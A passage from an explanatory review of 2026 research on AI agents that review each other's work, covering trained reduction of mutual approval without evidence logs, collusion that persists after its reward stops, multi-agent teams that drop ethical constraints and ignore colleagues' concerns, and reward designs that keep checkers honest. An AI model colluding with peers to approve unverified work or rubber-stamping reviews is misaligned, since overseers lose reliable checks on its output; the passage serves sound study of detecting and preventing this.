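Without the log, rejecting is always better, however competent the partner is. But a correct verdict based on the log earns more than rejecting everything.

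For messages, an agent earns the average of both agents' verdict rewards, which gives it a reason to send the evidence its partner needs. For work on its own task, it earns +1 or −1, depending only on whether the answer is correct. During training, the agents still saw the original points and learned that many of their rejections had been "wrong".

The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 192 games of six episodes, then tested it on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each. Collusion fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%, while task success barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. When the log could be sent, the trained agents accepted work about 92% of the time after receiving the log, as often as before training. Across both settings, they rejected 70% of faulty work, up from 25%.

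When the log could be sent, they still accepted without a complete log in 33% of verdicts, down from 47.5% before training. Some of those logs had arrived in full but were counted as incomplete because they were in a different format. With a looser test of completeness, the figure was 21%, down from 35%.

A trained agent also rarely accepted without the log when its partner was untrained. It did so in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 69% for the partner. One agent with the right incentives was therefore enough to prevent most mutual approval, but it didn't change its partner's behavior.

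When Luo and colleagues trained only the reviewer, leaving out the reward for an agent's own task, task success fell to 81% early in training, compared with 86% for the untrained model. The same weights do both jobs, so changing how the model reviews can also change how it does its own tasks.

### Does the habit outlast the reward?

Agents in this game collude because the reward taught them to. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether removing the reward stops them, using a version of the game with only code-checking tasks. For each of three models, Cahyono saved 15 histories at the point where a pair had accepted each other's work twice without the log, then continued each history under different conditions. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

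| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was necessary to start the collusion but not to maintain it. Under the penalty, an unsupported acceptance earns at most 10 points for being correct and always loses 10, so it can never score higher than a rejection. The agents were following their own record of what had worked before, even though it no longer benefited them. Similarly, ant workers kept with worker-laid eggs stop destroying them.

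Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy. After the reward stopped, the newcomer always rejected, which ended the pair's collusion. But the remaining agent still accepted without the log in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini.

If the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept too. Within five episodes, collusion had formed again in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna and 13 of 15 with Gemini. When both agents were new, it formed in only 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 runs, respectively. DeepSeek pairs colluded in every run either way. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer ran a different model. Mixing members between teams therefore breaks up collusion only if the reward for it is gone, and even then the agents that have learned to collude remain in use.

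Among the remedies that left the agents' memories intact, the most reliable was making the rule possible to follow. Once complete logs could get through, the agents accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. Cahyono studied only pairs that had begun colluding within ten episodes, so the habit of colluding may be weaker in pairs that take longer to form it.

### Teams that meet their goals but drop their constraints

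Review can fail even when agents are not rewarded for approval. Agents in the consultancies and software teams mentioned earlier shared a goal in their prompts but were not trained on the team's score. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared these teams on 12 tasks with single agents running the same model.

Ten tasks asked for business proposals, such as a plan to increase a bank's lending profits. They were based on situations in which US regulators had accused real companies of breaking the law. A grading model scored each proposal for business value and for ethics, using a rubric adapted from the principles Anthropic trains Claude to follow. The other two tasks asked for software, one program to recommend news articles when false stories attracted more views, and another to decide which hospital patients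 to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

The table shows how much working as a team changed each score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten business proposals | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

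With the newer model, the gap almost vanished in two of the three settings but persisted in the third. Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's, while two GPT models had no consistent gap. So the gap appears only in teams of some models, and only on some tasks.

Single agents sometimes refused to write a proposal, and each refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Without refusals, Opus 4.1's ethics gap on the original seven-point scale fell from 2.92 points to 2.27, which is still large (1.59 standard deviations). People who rated 74 of the proposals also scored the teams' proposals as less ethical, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents. The gap in their ratings was 0.87 standard deviations, half the 1.74 in the grading model's scores, so the grading model may overstate the difference.

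Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and give two reasons for the gap. The first is that agents can lose sight of a task's constraints when the task is split up. An agent asked only for financial projections tended not to consider whether the plan was fair, while a single agent saw the whole problem. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards against false stories. Among the teams, 37 of 50 relied on a language model, almost always without such safeguards.

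The second is that agents that noticed a problem failed to correct the others. In the consultancies, colleagues ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the agents that sent them. An agent that refused to take part therefore lost influence, and the agents that carried on produced the final proposal. In the software teams, reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work. One reviewer approved a plan that maximized false stories, although its own part of the program was more balanced.

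None of this is defection as defined here, because the agents were helping their team reach its goal. Agents can cooperate within a team and still behave badly towards others. Adding reviewers alone didn't eliminate the bad behavior, and team structure made little difference across 90 differently organized consultancies.

### Keeping the checker's reward separate

Giving agents a share of the team's reward can discourage free-riding, but it can also give a checker a reason to approve bad work. Suppose a team earns 10 points for every item its checker approves, even a faulty one, because the score can't detect faults. The checker earns 1 point for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one. If it also receives a fraction β of the team's points, it earns 10β − 1 for approving a faulty item and 1 for rejecting it. The checker therefore earns more by approving faulty items when β exceeds 0.2.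 If the score did detect faults, sharing it would do no harm, but the team would have much less need for a checker.

*AgentV-RL* (2026) describes a checker whose reward doesn't depend on the team's score. The checker gets +1 if its verdict matches the known truth and −1 if it doesn't. This removes the conflict of interest, but a checker that approves everything still gets an average reward of 0.74 when 87% of the work is correct. A developer could fix this by making half the training examples faulty, so that blind approval gets an average reward of zero. The evidence-based reward in *PROVE* doesn't need this adjustment.

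Separate rewards may not be enough if one model uses the same weights to write answers and grade them. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains that training can then raise the reward by making the grader more lenient. To counter this, the paper proposes continuing to train the grader on examples with known answers and penalizing it for approving items that should fail.

The checker also needs a reason to keep checking. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, list shared rewards combined with penalties for idling as one cause of agents abandoning their assigned roles. Under those incentives, a checker with nothing to review might start producing work itself, which would give it a stake in what it later approves. The researchers also found that telling agents not to collude was often not enough when the environment didn't enforce the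 instruction.

An evidence-based reward requires a rule about what evidence a decision needs and a way to confirm, outside the agents' control, that the evidence arrived. The rule "merge this code only after the tests pass" meets both conditions. Whether a bank's lending plan treats customers fairly is a matter of judgment, so a checker for the consultancies would have to be trained on cases that people had already assessed. Its reward would be no more reliable than those assessments.
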